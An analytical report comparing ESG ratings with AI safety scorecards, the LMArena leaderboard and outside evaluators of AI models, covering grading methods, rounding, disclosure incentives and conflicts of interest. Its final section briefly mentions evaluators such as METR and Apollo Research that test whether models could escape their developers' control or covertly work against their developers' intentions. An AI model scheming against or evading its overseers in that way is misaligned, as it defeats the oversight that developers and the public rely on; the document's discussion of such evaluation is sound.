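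They also found that companies with high carbon emissions gained from the new method, probably because many already reported in detail. A score that rewards disclosure can rise even for a heavy polluter. However, companies with high emissions relative to their size later reduced that ratio, so some conduct did change. An older study they cite found that companies with poor first ratings improved their performance more than companies with good ones.

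*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* examined how companies responded to MSCI's upgrades and downgrades. Companies did not change how much they invested, and their environmental and social management did not measurably change. Their governance improved after a downgrade and worsened after an upgrade. The study measured management with MSCI's own scores, so even the governance result could partly reflect better paperwork.

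### Past scores that changed later

Refinitiv applied its new method to old scores too. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compared downloads of the same data and found that this was part of a wider practice of revising old scores. *Discussion of "Rewriting History II"* (Liang, 2021) reports that 87% of the scores in their sample fell between September 2018 and September 2020. Refinitiv announced the April 2020 change in a press release, but Liang notes that it often revised old scores without telling the public.

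The revisions affect whether ESG ratings appear to help investors. *Is History Repeating Itself?* found that companies with higher scores had better stock market performance when it used the rewritten data, but not when it used the original data. A rater can have a good reason to revise old scores, since users may want a series that follows one method throughout. But an investor in 2015 could not have used a score calculated in 2020. The researchers could detect the difference only because they had kept an old copy of the data.

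### European rules since July 2026

The European Union's ESG Ratings Regulation has applied since 2 July 2026. It makes the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) the direct supervisor of raters that operate in the EU, as ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* explains. Raters already active on 2 January 2025 had to notify ESMA if they wanted to continue, and had until 2 November 2026 to apply for authorisation, according to Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources*.

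A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) summarises two sets of detailed rules that followed in July. One specifies what raters must disclose about their products to the public, users and the companies they rate. This should make disagreements easier to trace, since Berg and colleagues had to interview raters to learn what some of their indicators meant. The other specifies how raters must separate their ratings from their other activities. Separation may keep salespeople away from analysts, but a parent company that earns money from both businesses still gains if a generous rating keeps a client.

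A fund manager may reprint an authorised rater's grade, for example in marketing material, without becoming subject to the regulation. Because this exemption covers only grades from authorised raters, ESMA issued a *Public Statement on Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026) for the months before raters are authorised.

The regulation's stated aims are transparency, comparability and quality, according to *ESG Ratings Regulation*, a summary by the Austrian regulator FMA. Azarmsa and Shapiro, in *The Market for ESG Ratings*, argue that regulators should not also aim for agreement between raters. In their model, two raters have limited resources and can each study one topic well or two topics less well. Investors learn most when one rater specialises in environmental matters and the other in social matters, which is also when the ratings disagree most. But an investor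 who insists on good results in both gets little use from one specialist's rating alone, so competition can push both raters to cover both topics, as could rules that impose a common method.

### The price and the value of disagreement

Azarmsa and Shapiro's argument applies better to differences in scope than to the 0.59 correlation between raters on who chairs the board, where at least one rater must be wrong or using different data. Such errors leave users unsure which companies are better. They also give companies less reason to improve, because work that one rater rewards may get no credit from another.

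Disagreement among raters also makes it easy to find a flattering grade. If six raters' scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.54, about half of all companies will be in the top fifth of at least one rating, compared with only a fifth if the raters agreed perfectly. A fund that wants to advertise its holdings as leaders can choose which rating to quote. This differs from ordinary rating shopping, because companies do not choose who rates them.

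An investor can get a more accurate measure by averaging all six ratings than by using one. If the raters were measuring the same quality equally well and their errors were unrelated, each rating would have a correlation of 0.73 with the true quality, and the average of the six would have a correlation of 0.94. The real benefit is smaller because raters read many of the same company reports, so their errors are related. The companies that Refinitiv marked down in 2020 later improved their scores at S&P Global too.

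Varied ratings also limit the damage from any one rater's mistake, but only if investors use them. American ESG funds could choose from at least five well-known ratings but followed MSCI's, so the other ratings would do little to keep an MSCI error from misdirecting the funds' money.

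## The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index grades leading AI companies on how they manage the risks of their technology. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it about twice a year. As with ESG ratings, companies don't choose their grader, and their grades depend heavily on what they disclose. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies.

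### From evidence to grade

The institute chooses 37 indicators and sorts them into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests that companies and outsiders run on current models.
- Current harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, serious incidents, privacy and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers companies' published plans for identifying and handling severe risks.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
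- Governance and accountability (4) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and positions on AI policy.

Staff gather evidence on each company from system cards, research papers, news reports and other public material. They also send the companies a survey of about 35 questions, which five of the nine answered in 2026. All this goes into grading sheets, which the institute sent to a panel of seven outside experts on 3 June.

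The sheet for existential safety, for example, lists each company's number of publications on technical safety research since 2023: 46 for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, and none for four of the others. Reviewers also read about each company's strategy, its monitoring of models used internally and its support for outside researchers, and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Grades range from A, for a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards, to F, for no credible strategy. Anthropic received a D+ despite having the most publications.

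Each reviewer grades only the domains that suit their expertise, giving every company one letter grade per domain. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Because the domains count equally, an indicator in a domain with few indicators can matter more than one in a domain with many. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each governance indicator would determine 4.2% of the overall score and each information-sharing indicator only 1.7%.

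Reviewers do not grade the indicators separately. This makes it hard to explain why the index's grades differ from another scorecard's, because the method Berg and colleagues used on ESG ratings requires indicator scores as well as overall scores.

### Results and the grade scale

The first edition, in November 2024, graded six companies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute announced that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*). The order of the top three has not changed since. The table compares the latest results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December.

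| Company | December 2025 | Answered survey | July 2026 | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | Yes | 2.66 (C+) | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | Yes | 2.28 (C) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | Yes | 2.01 (C) | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | No | 1.32 (D+) | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | Yes | 0.88 (D-) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | No | 0.87 (D-) | No |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | Yes | 0.65 (F) | No |
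| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | No | 0.47 (F) | No |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) | No |

The Future of Life Institute has published two versions of the index's grade scale. The one on the web page uses only whole letters, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. The one in the full report and the two-page summary adds pluses and minuses, so that a C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B- 2.7. The published grades must come from the second scale, because the first has no C+. All nine overall grades fit the second scale if each number is the minimum score for its grade. Anthropic's 2.66 is then just short of a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 just short of a C+.

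If the institute rounded to the nearest grade instead, Anthropic would get a B- and OpenAI a C+. The headline finding that no company did better than a C+ therefore depends on the rounding rule. The report also gives OpenAI a C in the table of results but a C+ in the paragraph that introduces the table.

OpenAI's drop from C+ to C reflects a change of only 0.03. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+. Readers can't tell how much the scores vary by chance, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. As a rough illustration, suppose that four reviewers graded each domain, that their grades typically differed from the true value by 0.7 points, and that their errors were independent. The overall score would then have a typical error of about 0.14. The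 changes among the top companies could easily be due to chance, but xAI's fall of 0.52 would be hard to explain that way.

### One set of evidence for seven reviewers

When the reviewers make the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be shared evidence than copying. If the institute's staff overlook an incident or misread a policy, all seven reviewers may be misled, and more reviewers reading the same evidence would add little independent judgment. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful. But seven volunteers would struggle to research nine companies on their own, and shared evidence at least ensures that they judge each company on the same facts.

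The institute doesn't say whether reviewers see one another's grades before they submit their own. It describes no meeting or second round, and reviewers use the blank sheets to pick a grade for each company. This is consistent with independent grading but doesn't rule out discussion.

Keeping each reviewer's grades confidential gives reviewers less reason to herd to protect their reputations, but readers can't tell whether an average of C came from seven Cs or from a mixture of Bs and Ds. The institute could publish the range of grades for each domain without naming the reviewers.

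The reviewers' published comments show some disagreement. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

Six of the panel's seven members also graded the December 2025 edition, and four of those six graded the July 2025 edition too. A stable panel makes editions easier to compare, because a change in grade is less likely to come from a new reviewer with different standards. It also means most reviewers know how the panel graded each company last time. The sheets repeat much of the earlier evidence.

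Changes in the domain grades suggest that reviewers were not merely repeating themselves. Anthropic fell from B to C+ on risk assessment and rose from B- to B on governance, while Google DeepMind rose from C to B- on information sharing. The leaders' overall scores barely moved because gains in some domains offset losses in others.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in all six domains. They may be more careful than the rest, but a reviewer's good overall impression of a company could also raise its grade in several domains, as may happen with ESG ratings. Each reviewer's grades would help show how much of the pattern comes from particular reviewers.

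### Better disclosure and better conduct

The institute's web page lists ways for companies to raise their future scores with "relatively modest effort", but some would take much more, such as preventing OpenAI's leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group or building a substantial safety team at xAI. Other suggestions mainly require a document, such as a safety framework or a public whistleblowing policy.

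One of the 37 indicators is whether a company completed the institute's own survey, and the answers provide evidence for several others. In both recent editions, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Meta rose from sixth to fourth when it began answering, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh when it stopped. But careful companies may be more willing to answer, and reviewers had other reasons to mark xAI down, including gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities.

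Meta's domain grades also suggest that disclosure helped. They rose for risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, where a company can often earn credit by describing what it does. But its grade for current harms, which depends more on how its products behave, fell from D+ to D-. The comparison is imperfect because the institute had just added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the current harms domain. Meta had also carried out more internal and external tests of its models, so its better grade for risk assessment partly reflects a change in conduct.

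Whistleblowing policies are a clearer example, because the Future of Life Institute separately examines whether a policy is public, how good it is and how the company has treated people who spoke out. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its full policy. The institute says it did so only after journalists revealed that the company had used highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. That December, the institute praised Anthropic for sharing details of its policy and promising to publish it. Anthropic had published the policy by the next edition, and its governance grade rose.

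The institute judged the quality of these policies by scoring each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, giving zero wherever it had no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Google has not published a dedicated policy and earned much of its score by describing its rules in the survey. Anthropic received full marks for protections specific to AI, such as those for employees who report breaches of its safety framework. It scored zero on all five items about how a company runs and checks its system, which include staff training and outside certification.

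The index lists no public cases of retaliation at Anthropic before or after the company published its policy, so it is unclear from the record whether the policy changed its conduct. Anthropic had already given up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024. Meta's conduct diverged sharply from its policy, which scored almost as well as those of its main rivals. The company obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops a former director from promoting her memoir about Meta, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach, and reviewers marked it down for this. Checking a company's record makes box-ticking less rewarding if reviewers give the record enough weight.

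In December 2025 the institute praised xAI for publishing a safety framework. In the next edition, reviewers found that the framework didn't link a breach of xAI's risk thresholds to any decision about releasing a model, and xAI's grade for frameworks fell from D+ to D.

Anthropic's grade in the same domain rose from C+ to B- even though the company had weakened an important promise. It had committed to pause development on its own if risks became too high. In February 2026 it replaced this with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers also found Anthropic's framework the most detailed and noted its provisions for outside review, which may explain the better grade. Without separate grades for each indicator, readers can't see how the panel weighed the weaker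 promise against the extra detail.

Companies have been slower to do the expensive work the index measures. None ran a *human uplift trial* on the model the institute graded. Such a trial tests whether people with access to an AI model are better able to cause serious harm than people without it. Almost none had outsiders independently review their safety tests. A company can't easily satisfy either indicator by writing a policy.

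### A publisher with a cause

The companies do not pay for their grades, so the index avoids the main reason for leniency in credit ratings. The Future of Life Institute also says in its summary that the reviewers are volunteers. But the institute may have a reason to be strict, because it campaigns for tighter control of AI and low grades support its case. Its home page lists the index alongside projects such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The American Bazaar reported that when the December 2025 results came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said companies were on a dangerous course and partly blamed a lack of regulation.

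Some reviewers also take public positions. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, is quoted on the index's web page calling companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". The institute says it chose panel members for their expertise and absence of conflicts of interest, presumably meaning ties to the companies rather than views on policy.

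Two indicators directly reward companies for supporting policies close to the institute's own. One records whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The other tracks companies' positions on AI safety laws. To earn an A for information sharing, a company must advocate stronger standards in public and in legislation.

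There is a good argument for grading lobbying, since it is part of a company's conduct and a company that asks for regulation in public but opposes it in private is less believable on other matters. But the indicator is based on the assumption that the laws being lobbied on would reduce risk, and a careful company might sincerely think that a particular bill would not.

These two indicators probably have little effect on the ranking. If the indicators in the domain were weighted equally, these two would make up about 3.3% of the overall score. A company that went from an F to an A on both would gain 0.13 points, about half the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reviewers can give them more weight, but Z.ai got only a D for information sharing even though its chief executive had signed the statement.

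The choice of domains matters more. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the grade, although the institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. Without this domain, Anthropic would score about 2.9, a B-, and OpenAI about 2.4, a C+. The order of the top three would stay the same. The institute publishes the domain grades, so readers can leave this domain out if they consider existential risks remote, or give it more weight if they consider them the most important.

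### Objections and the institute's answers

The most basic objection is that the index may measure openness more than safety. The institute concedes that it struggles to tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. It therefore chooses indicators on which public evidence reveals meaningful differences. This makes the grades easier to support but leaves out important practices. For example, the index does not assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

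The index may also have been unfair to Chinese companies. When Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek received failing grades in July 2025, the institute cautioned that some of the norms it was scoring, such as self-governance and information sharing, are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Since December 2025 it has given reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules that apply in each domain. Both companies rose to a D in the December edition. In the next, Z.ai fell to a D- and DeepSeek to an F, although reviewers still had the summary. The grades alone don't show how much unfairness, if any, the summary removed.

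One reviewer objected that the current harms domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", because much of it relied on benchmarks. The institute agrees that benchmark scores are a minimum standard and says it will try to cover harms that are harder to measure. Its new indicators on incidents and military use cover some of these.

Because reviewers set their own weights, two experts could agree on every fact and still give different grades. The institute acknowledges this but prefers to leave room for expert judgment. Discretion also makes the index harder to game, because a company can't calculate how many points a new policy will earn. Berg and colleagues found that weights explained little of the disagreement among ESG raters, but no one can check whether the same is true of this panel because the reviewers' grades are confidential.

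### Who uses the grades

The index gets wide press coverage. The institute lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that featured the December 2025 edition. That month, Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) highlighted the poor grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) focused on the gap between companies' practices and emerging standards. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened commitments, then gave letter grades and changes in rank. Readers who see only the letter grades will not know that OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points.

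Press coverage shows that people hear about the grades, but not that they act on them. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), an article in the trade publication eWEEK, linked the results to "vendor governance", the checks that businesses make on their suppliers. That gives buyers a reason to take an interest, but it isn't evidence that any buyer changed a decision. The institute mentions "policymakers, researchers, and practitioners who rely on the Index", but names none of them in that passage. A procurement policy, an investment rule or a bill that cited the grades would be stronger evidence of reliance.

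The best-documented response comes from the graded companies. The institute hopes to create "reputational pressure", and five companies thought it worth answering a long survey, knowing that the institute would publish the results. In December 2025 the institute advised Meta to complete the survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. The advice may not have been the reason, since Meta had also reorganised its AI leadership and begun to discuss severe risks more openly.

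## Other AI scorecards and leaderboards compared

Four other scorecards have graded many of the same companies as the AI Safety Index. These scorecards differ widely in budget and method, and not all are up to date.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks. Its first ratings, described in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, graded companies out of 5 and drew on all their public documents. By July 2025, when Semafor covered a new edition in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, SaferAI was scoring only the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest scores, for 12 companies. They predate the framework Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

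Stein-Perlman (2025) ran AI Lab Watch alone and without funding, grading seven companies on what they were doing to prevent an AI catastrophe, and stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. The weights and many of the scores were judgment calls. In the announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and described the site mainly as a collection of information.

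The Seoul Commitment Tracker checks whether 16 companies kept the promise they made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to adopt policies for testing their most advanced models against "red lines". The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, reported in February 2025 that most of them had fallen short, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group planned to update the tracker as companies changed their policies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, once said it had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for about a year.

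Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on how much they disclose. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, two of the companies the index grades. Wan and colleagues say these ties did not affect the scores.

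### The latest scores side by side

The table shows companies that appear in at least two of the scorecards with numerical scores. AI Lab Watch's figures are simple averages of its seven category scores.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, 2025 | Transparency index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | 26% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% | 16% | 35 |
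| Google | 2.01 (C) | 20% | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | 5% | 31 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | – | – | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% | 5% | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | – | 1% | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | – | – | 18 |
| Amazon | – | 18% | – | 39 |
| Microsoft | – | 18% | 2% | – |

Eight companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the transparency index, and the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.79, where 1 means the orders are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. That is high for two scorecards that measure such different things, but most of it comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google taking the top three places in both. Among the other five companies the correlation is only 0.2. The dates also differ, since the transparency index covered models from the first half of 2025.

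The AI Safety Index and SaferAI agree even more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.9, but they share only five companies. Their rankings differ only in that SaferAI puts Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, by one percentage point. Two random orderings of five companies would match this well about 4% of the time, so the agreement is probably not luck. However, one revised framework could change the result.

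The transparency index ranks IBM first with a score of 95, more than twice Anthropic's 46. The other scorecards in the table all rank Anthropic first, but none of them grades IBM, or Writer and AI21 Labs, which came second and third for transparency. Among the eight companies graded by both the transparency index and the AI Safety Index, Anthropic has the highest transparency score.

The gap between IBM and Anthropic is mostly a difference of scope, one of the three sources of disagreement that Berg and colleagues found in ESG ratings. The transparency index has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as training data, human labour and computing power. IBM earned all 34 of these points and Anthropic earned 3, which accounts for 31 of the 49 points separating them. None of the AI Safety Index's six domains covers these inputs.

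### Agreement about safety frameworks

The scorecards overlap most on safety frameworks. Both SaferAI and the AI Safety Index put Anthropic's first, and both found that some companies had weakened their promises. The grades look far apart, with Anthropic's framework getting a B- from the AI Safety Index's reviewers and 34% from SaferAI. SaferAI compares frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop it. Its median score was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could reach 51% just by matching the best score any competitor had achieved on each criterion.

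SaferAI scores each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for something the company never mentions to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Saying the company "will" do something earns more than saying it "may consider" doing it. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified.

The two graders most likely agree because they read the same frameworks. SaferAI's researchers also knew the other scorecards' results and could have moved their own scores closer, but their ranking of Meta suggests they didn't. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the AI Safety Index also put Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI still ranked Meta slightly higher, because Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. SaferAI publishes a quotation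 and its reasoning for each of its 780 scores, so readers can check whether the evidence supports them.

But the same framework can mislead both graders. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. They acknowledge that their method gives credit for written commitments without judging their quality. A company could earn points for setting danger thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit and then choosing an auditor who lacks expertise or independence.

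SaferAI also has a conflict of interest. It helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its safety framework, then ranked that framework third of 12, ahead of those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and G42's framework may well deserve its score. But a company that gets help from its grader will probably learn what the grader looks for, as companies that buy governance advice from ISS may. Readers could exclude G42 from the ranking without changing the order of the others.

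### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The transparency index is the easiest of these scorecards to prepare for. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point, and companies know in advance what earns the point. Of these, 34 cover inputs, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse. All 13 companies got the point for publishing a log of changes to the model, which is worth as much as naming the outside bodies that tested it for risks before release.

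Participating companies write a report addressing every indicator, and two researchers score each answer separately. In 2025 the researchers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people awarding points at random, at the same average rate, would have agreed about half the time. Yes-or-no questions make agreement easier, but scorers who agree can still reward an answer that gives the public little information.

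The researchers send each company its draft scores and invite a response. In 2025 companies corrected, clarified or added to their answers on an average of 19 indicators, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work it puts into replying, and these gains are large compared with the 11-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

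Fewer companies now submit reports to be scored. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies approached in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% (seven of 23) did in 2025. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic, from public sources and left out the remaining ten. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined and received no score, which spared them a possible low one.

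The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Writing a report lets a company reveal information that wasn't public, but less open companies may also be less willing to write one. To separate the two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as its model weights. On these, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6 and the others 3.5, so the first group was more open, though by a smaller proportion than in the total scores.

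The researchers also miss things when they search for themselves. For the six companies without reports, they gave the same task to an AI agent. It found information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. They combined the two sets of findings, but people still had to check the agent's results because some were irrelevant.

### How IBM reached 95

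IBM's score rose from 64 in 2024 to 95 in 2025. That year, the researchers first gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples. This could be a sign of box-ticking, though many of the answers contain information that other companies keep secret. For example, IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, and Writer was the only other company to give such a figure. A company has to tell the public something new to earn that point, but nobody outside the company has to confirm the number.

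Other points have been easier to earn. Under the old rules, a company could get credit for a description of its model's capabilities as vague as "text generation". In the 2025 edition, the developer must instead say which capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company can still get some points by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it, which is useful to know but doesn't answer the original question.

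Large companies seem to do just enough to avoid embarrassment. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions about data and legal risk before they buy.

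### Why the average rose and fell

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Much of the rise followed a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information, but in 2024 they asked companies for reports, and the average company disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators. The practices it described may not have changed. For example, several companies earned points by explaining that they did not use human labour to create training data.

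Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summed up the fall as "AI companies grew less transparent this year." The report comes from the same Stanford institute that houses the transparency index, so it is not independent confirmation. Its summary also overstates the change. The average for the nine companies graded in both years fell by only about 6 points, from roughly 55 to 49. The rest of the 17-point drop came from grading a different set of companies. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22.

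Even the 6-point fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and left only nine of the 100 unchanged. Comparing what a company disclosed about the same subject in both years is more reliable, and it shows that some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data. Neither did so in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, had described in detail which behaviours it restricted in Llama 2 but published no similar description for Llama 4.

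### Disclosure and safety

One objection to the transparency index is that a company can be open about a dangerous model or secretive about a safe one. IBM scored 95 because it answered almost every question about its models, which are small compared with those of the leading developers. This doesn't show that IBM would handle a more dangerous model better than Anthropic would. Likewise, Anthropic's silence about its training data is weak evidence of whether its safeguards would stop an attacker.

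Wan and colleagues present the index as a measure of transparency, not safety. They value transparency because, they argue, outsiders need information to pursue goals such as holding companies to account and reducing harm. This argument works well for some indicators. To meet one, a company must publish the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests, and only IBM did so. To meet another, a company must have tested for risks before releasing its model and published the results at release, which four of the 13 companies did.

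Someone interested in safety would learn more from the separate scores for risks and for safeguards built into the model than from the total score, which also includes points for water use, organisation charts and future product plans. On the five indicators about risks, IBM scored 100%, Anthropic, OpenAI and AI21 Labs 60%, and Google and Meta 20%. On safeguards, IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored 80%. OpenAI does much better than Google on these subjects, although Google has the higher total.

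### Choosing the best of 27 attempts

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard of AI models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. The leaderboard ranks models by capability and popularity and doesn't measure how safe a model or its developer is, but it provides the clearest example of rating shopping in AI.

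*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, reported that LMArena let a few large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. If all 27 were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The bias would fade if LMArena kept collecting votes on the chosen version after release, but the developer could already have advertised the first score.

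Private testing also let a developer promote a version that the public could not get. Meta advertised the second-place LMArena rank of an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, but the version it released came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and changed its rules.

Singh and colleagues also found that large developers received far more data from the site. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with freely available weights together got about 30%. In their experiment, training a model on more of this data more than doubled its win rate on a related test. A developer can therefore use the leaderboard's data to do better on it without necessarily making its model more useful elsewhere. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which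 had models on the leaderboard and stood to gain from rules that helped smaller developers.

LMArena disputed several of the findings. It said every developer was welcome to submit models, and that one developer's decision to test more versions was not unfair to the others. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense, because the public could not use them. It objected that the researchers' simulation treated all versions as equally good, when a developer might have found a better one.

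These are reasonable points, since trying several versions and releasing the best is a normal way to improve a product. But a reader who sees only the winning score can't tell how much of it is luck. LMArena could solve this by publishing how many versions each developer tested, and nothing else about them. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including a limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores. Banks shopping for mortgage ratings could hide unwanted opinions much as AI developers can hide low scores.

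## Evaluators with private access to AI models

Scorecard makers mostly have to rely on what a company says about what happens inside it. A few evaluators can check for themselves, because developers let them test unreleased models, read internal documents and, since the autumn of 2026, work in the developers' offices. The nonprofits METR and Transluce take no fee for this work, but the developer still decides whether to give an evaluator access, what it may see and how much it may publish.

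### Who tests the models

METR studies what AI models can do without human help and whether their developers could lose control of them. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, published from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers cooperated on 12 of them, all covering models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could test without permission because anyone can download them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered more companies, drawing on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

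Other evaluators specialise. Apollo Research tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which researchers call scheming. Transluce studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation, SecureBio studies biological risks, and Goodfire, a company, analyses the computations inside a model. The British and American governments run their own evaluators, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both formerly called AI Safety Institutes. These two don't need developers' money but still need their cooperation to test a model before release.

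Several evaluators may test the same model. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs. Outside testers of its o3 model received early versions and release candidates.

Funding for this work has grown quickly. In late 2025, METR (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough to fund 14 such programmes for a year. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

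Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

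Skilled people are harder to add than money. Brundage and colleagues list growing quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges for AI auditing. In the autumn of 2026, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for a little over 11 weeks, or only slightly more than half a year's work for one person.

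### Dependence without a fee

METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. The access is harder to replace than the tokens. Moody's and S&P could rate a company's bonds from its public accounts even if the company refused to pay, but METR can't test an unreleased model or read a private risk report without the developer's permission. Until laws require outside audits, most developers are free to refuse.

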